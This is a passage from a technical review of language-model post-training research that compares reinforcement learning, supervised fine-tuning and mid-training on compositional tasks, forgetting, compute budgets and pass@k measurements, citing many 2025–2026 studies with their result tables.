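Other experiments on combining skills gave different results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate mathematical skills produced strong results on each, often above 69%, but rarely helped with problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this was because nothing in the training rewarded combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

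Rewarding combinations isn't always enough either. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes RL on chains of three to five algebra problems, each using the result of the one before. RL gave large gains if the preceding SFT had included chains of two, and no gain if SFT had covered only separate problems. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found less benefit from RL on program-writing tasks with models of up to 32 billion parameters. SFT supplied the ability to combine operations, and RL maintained that ability but didn't extend it to longer combinations.

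In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) measured how often models succeeded before RL, and this success rate explains much of the disagreement. The task has two operations on a five-digit string. "Rotate" moves the first digit to the end, and "add" raises the first digit by three, dropping any carry. Applying "rotate" and then "add" to 48215 gives 82154 and then 12154. Test problems used two to four operations, with at least one of each kind, and a response counted as correct only if every intermediate string was right.

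Qu gave three small models different SFT data and then applied the same RL procedure to each. These are their pass@1 scores on 150 new problems before and after RL:

| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rotate" only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| "Rotate", then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| "Rotate", then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
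| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After SFT on both operations separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 combined problems in 64 attempts at each. RL did not improve the two Qwen models because there were no correct responses to reinforce. A hundred combined examples were enough to change this, and with 300, Qwen2.5 scored 86.8% after RL.

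Gemma, the exception, also scored zero on the test problems, but RL raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems used for RL at least once in 64 attempts each. RL probably started from these rare successes. They also show that a score of zero doesn't rule out occasional success. Even if all the problems were equally hard, a model with a true success rate of about 0.03% could fail all 9,600 attempts.

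Gemma's average is over three RL runs, so it also doesn't show how reliable the effect was. Each run may have learned about half the problems, or some runs may have found a first success early while others never did.

### Amplification, composition and acquisition

Qu uses these results to support describing a model's state before RL with two measurements. "Full-solution support" is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. "Primitive coverage" is how reliably the model performs the required step it is worst at when told which step to perform.

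| Regime | Individual steps | Complete solutions | What further training needs to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Within reach | Make successful solutions more likely, which RL does well |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Rare or absent | Reward combinations if the model ever finds them, or supply examples if it doesn't |
| Acquisition-limited | Unreliable or missing | Rare or absent | Teach the missing steps, usually by prediction, before or alongside RL |

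The regimes have no sharp boundaries, and where one gives way to the next depends on how many attempts an RL run can make. Qu interprets pass@k studies of released models as mostly describing amplification, and places the work of Yuan and colleagues in the composition-limited regime. Their model could already solve some combined problems at the start, unlike the two Qwen models that gained nothing.

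In a fourth case, a model solves whole problems but fails on the steps, which suggests to Qu that the test of the steps is wrong. Something close to this happened in the experiment, where models trained on "rotate" and 300 combined examples scored almost zero when asked to perform "add" alone but used it correctly inside some complete solutions. RL improved these models by 17 to 39 points. Models that performed both steps perfectly gained nothing from RL in two cases out of three.

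In this experiment, the rate of complete solutions was a better predictor of whether RL would work than the test of individual steps. Qu acknowledges that the step test hasn't been shown to improve the prediction, but it may still help developers decide how much supervised data a model needs. After 100 combined examples, all three models that already knew both operations began to solve test problems, while the three that knew only "rotate" still solved none.

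### Exposure in pre-training

Qu changed the supervised data given to models that other developers had pre-trained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all three stages by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on generated word problems.

Each problem starts as a graph of quantities and the arithmetic that links them. If a zoo has 2 elephants and three times as many lions, finding the total takes two operations (3 × 2 = 6, then 6 + 2 = 8). The number of operations sets the difficulty. A program can turn the same graph into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. A solution counts as correct only if it gets every quantity right, derives each one from the right earlier quantities and reaches the right final answer.

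In the main experiment, the researchers pre-trained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems and their worked solutions, with 2 to 10 operations per problem. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

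On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL only sharpened the model, raising pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems was used for RL. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, by up to 42 points. The reward soon stopped rising when RL used problems with 7 to 10 operations, which were too easy, or 17 to 20, which were too hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds real ability when pre-training has left room for improvement and the RL problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

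The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the most important result, because no training stage in that run included problems that long. RL trained the model on problems it could sometimes solve, and the improvement carried over to problems the base model almost never solved. The base model was given at most 128 attempts, so it is unknown whether it would have solved them in many thousands.

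A larger gain from RL doesn't necessarily mean a better final model. When a fifth of the pre-training data came from the hardest problems in its range, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With more hard problems in pre-training, RL added less, but the model was better before and after RL.

Another experiment varied how much of one subject the model saw in pre-training. Pre-training included zoo problems with up to 20 operations, but any school problems were the simplest kind, with two operations. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems at every level of difficulty. RL failed to teach the model to solve harder school problems when school problems had made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, raising pass@128 by up to 60 points. Once the model had some familiarity with school problems,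 it could apply the long chains of reasoning it had learned from zoo problems.

The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens on one narrow subject. The kind of exposure also matters, not just the amount. When simple school problems made up 1% of pre-training, RL on zoo problems alone gave little transfer to school problems, while using school problems for a tenth of the RL data raised pass@128 on them by more than 76 points. In another run, school problems made up only 0.1% of pre-training but had up to 20 operations, and RL on zoo problems alone then improved the model's performance on school problems.

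### Dividing compute between mid-training and RL

Zhang and colleagues then compared ways of spending the same amount of compute after pre-training. Mid-training predicted worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, mixed with some easier problems to limit forgetting, and RL practised on the same mix. To compare costs, they converted RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

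equivalent tokens = 5/3 × problems × responses per problem × tokens per response

The factor is 5/3 because prediction takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while this form of RL takes about ten: two to write the token, two to run the reference model and six to update the model being trained. With 1,024 problems per step, six responses to each and up to 2,048 tokens per response including the prompt, 100 steps of RL take as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

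Mid-training followed by RL outperformed RL alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. When compute was split between mid-training and RL, spending 20% on RL gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% on RL gave the highest pass@1 on the harder problems.

At budgets of 8.4 billion equivalent tokens and above, however, RL alone gave the best pass@128 on the hardest problems. With enough compute, RL may teach the model much of what mid-training would have supplied. The compute formula may also favour mid-training, because it counts every RL response at the maximum length. If typical responses were shorter, the RL runs used less compute than the comparison assumes.

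In the same setup, rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers during RL raised pass@1 by 4% to 5% on the hardest problems. Gernitis used a learned judge to score steps, but Zhang and colleagues could check each step against the graph that generated the problem.

### What mid-training preserves

Mid-training can also prepare a model for SFT. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu and colleagues tested this by training models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens. They trained some models only on C4, a web text dataset. For others, they mixed in code, mathematics, instructions, general questions and answers, or higher-quality web pages partway through. They then ran SFT on a narrower dataset and measured the prediction loss on new examples from it.

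For the billion-parameter model, the losses after SFT were:

| Data mixed into C4 | Python code | GSM8K | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 |
| 20% code | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 |
| 12% mathematics | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 |
| 5% instructions | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 |

Mid-training on code reduced the loss on Python by 0.286 nats, so the model gave the actual next token about a third more probability on average. Mid-training on mathematics also reduced the loss on GSM8K, but by less. Mid-training on data from a mismatched subject did little, and mid-training on instructions didn't help even on the LIMA examples. Mid-training helped most when the token frequencies in its data were closer to those in the SFT data than web text's were.

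Mid-training on mathematics also reduced forgetting. After SFT on GSM8K, the model's loss on web text was 3.018, compared with 3.134 without specialised mid-training. The researchers explain this with an upper limit on how much the loss on web text can rise during SFT. The limit depends on how far the two training directions conflict and on how much loss SFT still has to remove. A model that already predicts mathematical solutions well has less left to learn in SFT, so its parameters may need to change less.

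Keeping general text in the mix also seemed to help, though an earlier start may explain some or all of the difference. A 160-million-parameter model trained on a mix with 20% code had a loss of 2.134 on Python after SFT and 5.079 on web text. A model that switched entirely to code had losses of 2.219 and 5.369, although it had seen about twice as much code. But the mix began after 12.6 billion tokens and the switch after 83 billion, and the researchers' own tests show that timing matters. A mix with 80% code gave the best result when it began early but did worse than one with 10% code when it began late.

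The study measured prediction loss and included no RL. Since a lower loss doesn't guarantee better coverage, its results support mid-training as preparation for SFT more directly than as preparation for RL.

### Limits of small models and synthetic tasks

Results from small models can reverse in larger ones. In *Echo Chamber*, the 150-million-parameter models mostly wrote TinyGSM-style programs after RL. A billion-parameter model with the same training data wrote prose after RL, although before RL prose had been its rarest format and less accurate than its TinyGSM-style answers.

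Scale may also change which regime a task belongs to. Zhang and colleagues trained their models only on generated word problems, with a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens. A large model's training data combines skills in many more ways, so the model may occasionally solve a problem that a small model with the same individual skills would never solve. A developer who samples more attempts per problem will also find rarer successes. Controlled experiments can therefore show that RL needs some successes to learn from, but they can't establish which tasks a large model will succeed on.

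Synthetic tasks also have known steps and can be checked exactly. A mathematical proof may break down into steps in several ways, and some of the difficulty is in deciding what the steps should be. For proofs, Qu's measurement of primitive coverage would depend on the breakdown the researcher chose.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) first trained a model from scratch to simplify expressions by applying one rewriting rule at a time. RL then taught it to merge several rules into one valid step, and it solved problems that it had rarely solved before RL, even with many more attempts. They found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, a larger released model, simplified logic circuits. After RL, 16 attempts were enough for it to find short solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

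*Composition-RL* (2026) moves closer to ordinary mathematics by linking pairs of existing problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy after RL on linked pairs, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% and 58.5%, respectively. These are average scores for single attempts, so they don't distinguish sharpening from expansion. The experiments also used released models, whose training data is again unknown.

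None of these experiments shows RL supplying an elementary skill that prediction hadn't already taught in some form. The models that knew only "rotate" never learned "add" through RL, but Qu trained them for only 150 updates with one algorithm. Yuan and colleagues note that RL systems that predate language models learned skills from scratch, and they leave open whether RL could teach a language model both the individual functions and how to combine them.

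## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared from the same starting model

SFT uses the same prediction loss as pre-training, but like RL it comes late and trains only on responses to chosen prompts. Researchers have trained copies of the same model on the same questions, some with SFT and some with RL, to find out whether the effects of SFT are more like those of pre-training or those of RL.

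### Reinforcement learning before the end of pre-training

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL from many pre-training checkpoints of one model. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics. From each checkpoint they ran SFT, RL, and SFT followed by RL. The main experiment used questions resembling the grade-school problems in GSM8K. SFT used one worked solution per question. RL used GRPO with 32 responses per question and rewarded correct final answers, with a small extra reward for correct formatting.

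After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K on the first attempt, even with eight solved examples in its prompt. RL raised this to about 18% with no examples. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone beat SFT on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL, although it used no worked solutions. A common rule for dividing compute between model size and data would train a model this small on about 20 billion tokens, so RL was already effective well before that point.

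Sampling 32 responses per question greatly helps RL when the success rate is only 2%. If the model solved each question 2% of the time, 48% of the groups of 32 would contain at least one correct response.

RL was unreliable on the earliest checkpoints, however. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, changing only the random seed could make a run fail or succeed, though the failures stopped by 10 billion. Bansal and colleagues show two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint with almost identical training rewards, but one of them failed. Its reward on held-out questions reached only 0.1, which the model could earn for formatting alone, and its pass@32 on GSM8K fell. The 18% comes from a successful run, so it shows what RL could achieve at that checkpoint and may not be typical of a single run.

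RL was also weaker on the competition problems in MATH, where it improved on the base model but stayed behind SFT followed by RL at every checkpoint. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text scored higher both before and after RL, but gained no more from RL than the smaller model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pre-training substantially increased the gain from RL, and RL alone caught up with SFT. In a separate test on grade-school problems, sampling 64 responses per question instead of 5 made little difference to the final score. These results agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that pre-training data strongly affects what RL can add.

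### Expansion, sharpening and the order of training

At one checkpoint, SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, and RL after SFT raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. RL applied directly to the same checkpoint raised both. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL expands the range of problems a base model can solve, but that after SFT it only makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve. They suggest that SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which leaves little for the model to discover during RL.

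This is good evidence that the effect of RL depends on what came before it. But from 10 billion tokens on, direct RL and SFT followed by RL reached about the same pass@32. The two routes differed mainly in which step produced the gain, so RL after SFT may look like sharpening only because SFT had already raised pass@32. Thirty-two attempts are also few for telling expansion from sharpening, since a gain that looks like expansion at 32 attempts can look like sharpening at 1,000.

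### Changed rules

SFT and RL can also differ in how well their gains carry over to a changed task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". Other tests kept the rules but changed the cards' colour or the city.

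SFT and RL started from the same checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some SFT, and used equal compute:

| Task and change | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
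| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The rows for new directions give the share of individual steps that were correct, and the other rows give success on whole tasks.

Every score rose after RL and fell after SFT. SFT may have lowered the score on the new card values partly because a king always counted as 10 in training, so the model learned to ignore the rule in the prompt. This can't fully explain the difference, because RL trained on the same rule and would have rewarded the same shortcut. Another reason may be how far each method moved the model from its starting point.

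During RL, the model also received more feedback than a single score. After a wrong answer, the checking program returned a message and the model could try again. For the same compute, RL with ten checks per problem raised the score on the new card values by 6.0 points, while RL with one check raised it by only 0.5. Much of the improvement in the card game therefore came from trying again after feedback.

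RL did not work from every starting point. Without any SFT, the base model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer, and every RL run failed. RL also failed to restore performance on new rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. Chu and colleagues conclude that SFT is useful before RL, even though more of it made the model worse on changed tasks.

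In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and Zhang (2025) later disputed the claim that SFT merely memorises. They varied the instructions during SFT so that the model could no longer ignore them, and it then handled new instructions well. Adding worked reasoning helped with harder versions of a task, such as card problems with five cards instead of four, or larger grids in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the RL baselines. This shows that the failures Chu and colleagues observed aren't inherent in the prediction loss. It doesn't show that the two signals are equally good, because the worked reasoning gave SFT information that RL doesn't get from a final score.

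The length of training also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on long worked reasoning and found that performance on other subjects first fell, then recovered and improved as training continued. A short SFT run can therefore make the method look worse than it is. Training on correct, checked solutions improved performance across subjects, but training on poor ones harmed it. The models also became less safe as their reasoning improved. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap in generalization between the two methods partly to data, and filters the SFT examples to try to close it in models that handle images.

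### Forgetting

A model can learn a new task and get worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. Bansal and colleagues tested their models on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it almost unchanged. But the runs differed in more than the training signal. The SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times higher than the RL runs did, and the RL runs included a small KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

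Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the methods more carefully. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each method they tried dozens of settings and kept those with the best trade-off between the new task and older abilities. At the same performance on the new task, RL preserved more of the older abilities, even though it was trained without a KL penalty. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss of older abilities.

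To find out why, the researchers built a small version of the problem. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and it could do so by naming any digit of the right kind. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. One quantity predicted forgetting for both SFT and RL:

KL(starting model‖trained model), measured on the new task

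A curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the network's parameters had changed explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. This is useful because a developer can measure the divergence without testing everything the model might have forgotten.

RL tends to keep the divergence small because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose the image shows a 4, and the starting network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.1 and the odd digits 0.4 in total. If training removes the odd digits and rescales the rest, the network answers "4" 83% of the time and "8" 17% of the time. SFT on labels that always say "8" produces a network that is just as accurate but has moved much further:

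| Trained network | Accuracy on even or odd | KL(trained‖starting) |
|---|---|---|
| 83% "4", 17% "8" | 100% | 0.51 |
| Always "8" | 100% | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful model closest to the starting one. The proof requires a convex set of possible models, which real neural networks don't generally form. It also uses KL(trained‖starting), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(starting‖trained). This difference probably matters little in the digit experiment, where KL(trained‖starting) still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers don't know why a larger divergence on a new task damages old abilities, and they haven't tested the relationship in the largest models.

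### Loss, source of the text and diversity

Ordinary SFT and RL differ both in who writes the responses and in whether training uses the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences by training on science questions in four ways:

| Source of the responses | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | SFT on own correct responses: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
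| Another writer or model | Ordinary SFT: more forgetting | SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO: more forgetting |

The source of the text determined how much the model forgot, and using wrong responses made little difference. This contradicts Lai and colleagues, who attributed RL's advantage to the wrong responses. The result fits the derivation that links SFT on a model's own correct responses to RL. However, the test covered only one task and one small model.

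Two further experiments show that SFT on fixed examples need not cause more forgetting than RL. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. They also ran SFT on the outputs of a model that had already been through RL, and the new model had about the same balance of learning and forgetting as the RL model. The forgetting therefore depended on how far the target text was from what the model would have written, not on the prediction loss.

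SFT on another writer's text can move a model far from its starting point, as further pre-training can. SFT behaves much like RL when the training text is the model's own correct responses.

The way training scores a text may still matter for how much the model learns. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained models to predict what would happen after an action, such as what they would see after going to a table. One version used SFT to reproduce the exact description that followed. The other used RL, which let the model reason first and rewarded a prediction close enough in meaning to the real description, as measured by a separate model. The researchers then tested the models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks:

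| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| SFT on the next description | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RL on the next description | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| SFT, then RL on task success | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RL, then RL on task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Both versions learned from the same records of actions and results, but SFT made the models worse at the tasks and RL made them better. The RL version accepted different wordings, which may explain part of this difference. But it also trained on the model's own text and practised reasoning, while the SFT version did neither, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the loss. Later RL on task success removed most of the difference on ALFWorld.

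The diversity of the solutions also affects the comparison. Bansal and colleagues took their questions from OpenMathInstruct, which has about 23 worked solutions per question. When they used all of these solutions instead of one per question, SFT alone beat both RL and SFT followed by RL on pass@8 and pass@32, while SFT followed by RL was best on pass@1. The questions and the loss had not changed, so RL's earlier advantage over SFT depended partly on giving SFT only one way to solve each problem. Using all the solutions also gave SFT far more text, so variety may not account for the entire change.

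SFT still caused forgetting, lowering scores on general benchmarks whether it used one solution per question or all of them. More varied solutions seem to help a model find more ways to solve a problem, while forgetting seems to depend more on how far the training text is from the model's own writing.

### Problems that the model rarely solves

SFT on another writer's text can show the model solutions it wouldn't find itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps with either SFT or RL. They tested both versions on 1,000 questions, grouped by how many of eight attempts the original model got right. RL did better on questions the original model had solved at least three times. SFT did better on questions it had never solved, but also made the model fail some questions it had previously answered correctly.

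The worked solutions for SFT came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so the result reflects the quality of those solutions as well as the effect of the prediction loss. The test questions were separate from the training questions, so SFT taught the model more than the answers to particular problems. However, "never solved" means only that the model failed all eight attempts, which would happen about half the time for a question with an 8% success rate.

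Ma and colleagues used this finding to design ReLIFT, which mostly trains with RL but collects the questions on which every response fails. It then runs SFT on DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to those questions. In their tests, ReLIFT averaged 52.6%, compared with 46.9% for RL, 49.0% for SFT and at most 50.8% for SFT followed by RL.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) is a replication that casts doubt on that ranking. It reports two bugs in widely used SFT software. To save memory, trainers often split a batch of examples into smaller parts and add up their gradients. In some configurations, a bug in the DeepSpeed library let only the first part's gradient reach the optimizer, so the other parts had no effect on the update.

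The other bug gave each part of the batch equal weight, whatever its length. If one part had 100 response tokens and another had 10,000, each token in the shorter part counted 100 times as much. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of an SFT model from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed bug accounted for most of the difference.

With correct software, SFT followed by RL beat every method that mixed the two on average in mathematics:

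| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| ReLIFT, as rerun by Limozin and colleagues | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

The two columns use slightly different sets of benchmarks. The Llama results clearly show that SFT can help by giving RL enough successes to learn from at the start. After SFT, the model began RL with a training reward of about 60%, while ReLIFT's never passed 30% in 500 steps. When Limozin and colleagues cut RL from 500 steps to 50, SFT followed by RL still scored 55.6 on the Qwen model and used less than half the compute of ReLIFT.

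Ma and colleagues haven't released their SFT configuration, so Limozin and colleagues could only infer that the bugs affected it. If the bugs did affect it, the comparison between ReLIFT and ordinary SFT followed by RL is unreliable. The finding about hard questions is more secure, because a faulty SFT run would probably make SFT look less helpful than it is. It might also make the harm to performance on easy questions look worse than it is.

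The replication also suggests that RL can make up for some weaknesses in an SFT model. After SFT, the Qwen model scored 24.6% on the science questions in GPQA, about the same as guessing among four answers. RL on mathematics raised this to 40.6%. Chu and colleagues saw no such improvement when the rules of the task changed, perhaps because their SFT checkpoint had been trained for too long.

### Averaging the two updates

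Bansal and colleagues tried another way to combine SFT and RL, which they call parallel averaging. At every step, they calculate one SFT update and one RL update from the same parameters and apply the average. Each method keeps its own running statistics for choosing step sizes, so a large gradient from one doesn't distort the steps of the other.

Among the methods that used one solution per question, parallel averaging had the best pass@32 at every checkpoint tested. It also preserved the model's general abilities about as well as RL alone, while the methods with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points. The worked solutions may have introduced approaches the model rarely tried, while RL kept it close to its own way of writing.

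However, pass@1 was lower than with either RL or SFT alone. A developer who can check many answers might accept that, but a chatbot user who sees only one answer would be worse off. The result doesn't conflict with Limozin and colleagues, who compared methods by the average success of single attempts. Bansal and colleagues used software that the DeepSpeed bug doesn't affect. They gave the two updates equal weight throughout, so a better weighting schedule might improve pass@1.

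### Why SFT scores can mislead

Developers often start RL from the SFT checkpoint with the highest score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

Training on the same examples for eight passes instead of two raised the SFT score but visibly lowered the score after RL. Training on only the shortest solutions had a similar effect. The model learned them quickly because they were closer to what it already wrote, but it gained less from the RL that followed. But for the same amount of SFT, two passes through half the examples usually did better than one pass through all of them, both before and after RL.

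Pass@64 was a much better guide. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure after SFT and the final pass@1 after RL, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order:

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 after SFT | Pass@64 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
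| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

This fits the account of coverage, in which pass@1 can be a poor guide to what RL can reinforce. Prediction loss on new examples from the same dataset was also a good guide, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90. This loss rose when a model had seen the same examples too often, even while the model's SFT score was still improving. But the loss can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets, because some texts are harder to predict than others.

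SFT didn't improve every model's score after RL. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it greatly improved the score before RL but not after, and repeated passes made the final score worse. Qwen's pre-training may already have supplied much of what these SFT examples teach, but this is hard to check because the pre-training data is undisclosed.

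## Measurements of released models before and after each stage

In controlled experiments, RL can expand the range of problems a small model solves if the model already has the necessary skills and sometimes succeeds. Researchers disagree about whether RL does the same for the larger models that developers release. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prompted much of the debate by comparing RL-trained models with the original models. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had enough attempts.

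### Base models that overtake their RL versions

The mathematics comparisons covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the RL versions came from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which trained them with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH. Each model had 128 attempts per problem on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others. The base models usually caught up with the RL versions after tens or hundreds of attempts and then scored higher. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version at 128 attempts.

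On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about fifty programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and its RL version solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested the model at intervals:

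| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the decline at 256 attempts came later. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps make about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems, so too much repetition may have caused the later decline.

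The evidence of narrowing is weaker early in training. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, all six trained models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model on MATH500 when given 256 attempts (pass@256). On the new Omni-MATH problems, three did slightly better than the base model and three did worse. These runs look like almost pure sharpening, since pass@1 rose a lot and pass@256 hardly changed.

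Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model could already have written the RL model's solutions. For each of two AIME problems, they measured how well the base model predicted 16 responses from the RL model. The base model's average loss per token on these responses was as low as on the responses it was most likely to write itself.

However, a solution can have a low average loss even when the base model is very unlikely to produce a few decisive tokens. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 990 of them a probability of 0.95 and the other ten a probability of 0.05. The average loss is 0.08 nats per token, which is lower than the 0.11 for a response whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9. But the base model would sample all ten unlikely tokens only about once in ten trillion attempts.

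Unlike RL, distillation expanded the range of problems the model could solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This training uses next-token prediction, but as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the result also reflects the quality of R1's solutions.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k gives credit for a right answer even if the reasoning is wrong. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that large values of k therefore reward guessing. It proposes counting a problem only if the model solves it in at least a given share of its attempts. A problem solved in 1 attempt out of 1,000 would count towards pass@1,000 but not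 towards a score that requires 10% of attempts to succeed.

Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check whether the base model's rare correct answers were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 such problems and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. The RL model also solved 25, and reasoned correctly at least once on 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. Of the 6 hard problems they could judge for each model, the base model had a valid solution to 5 and the RL model to 4. The samples are small, but they suggest that many of the base model's rare successes came from correct reasoning.

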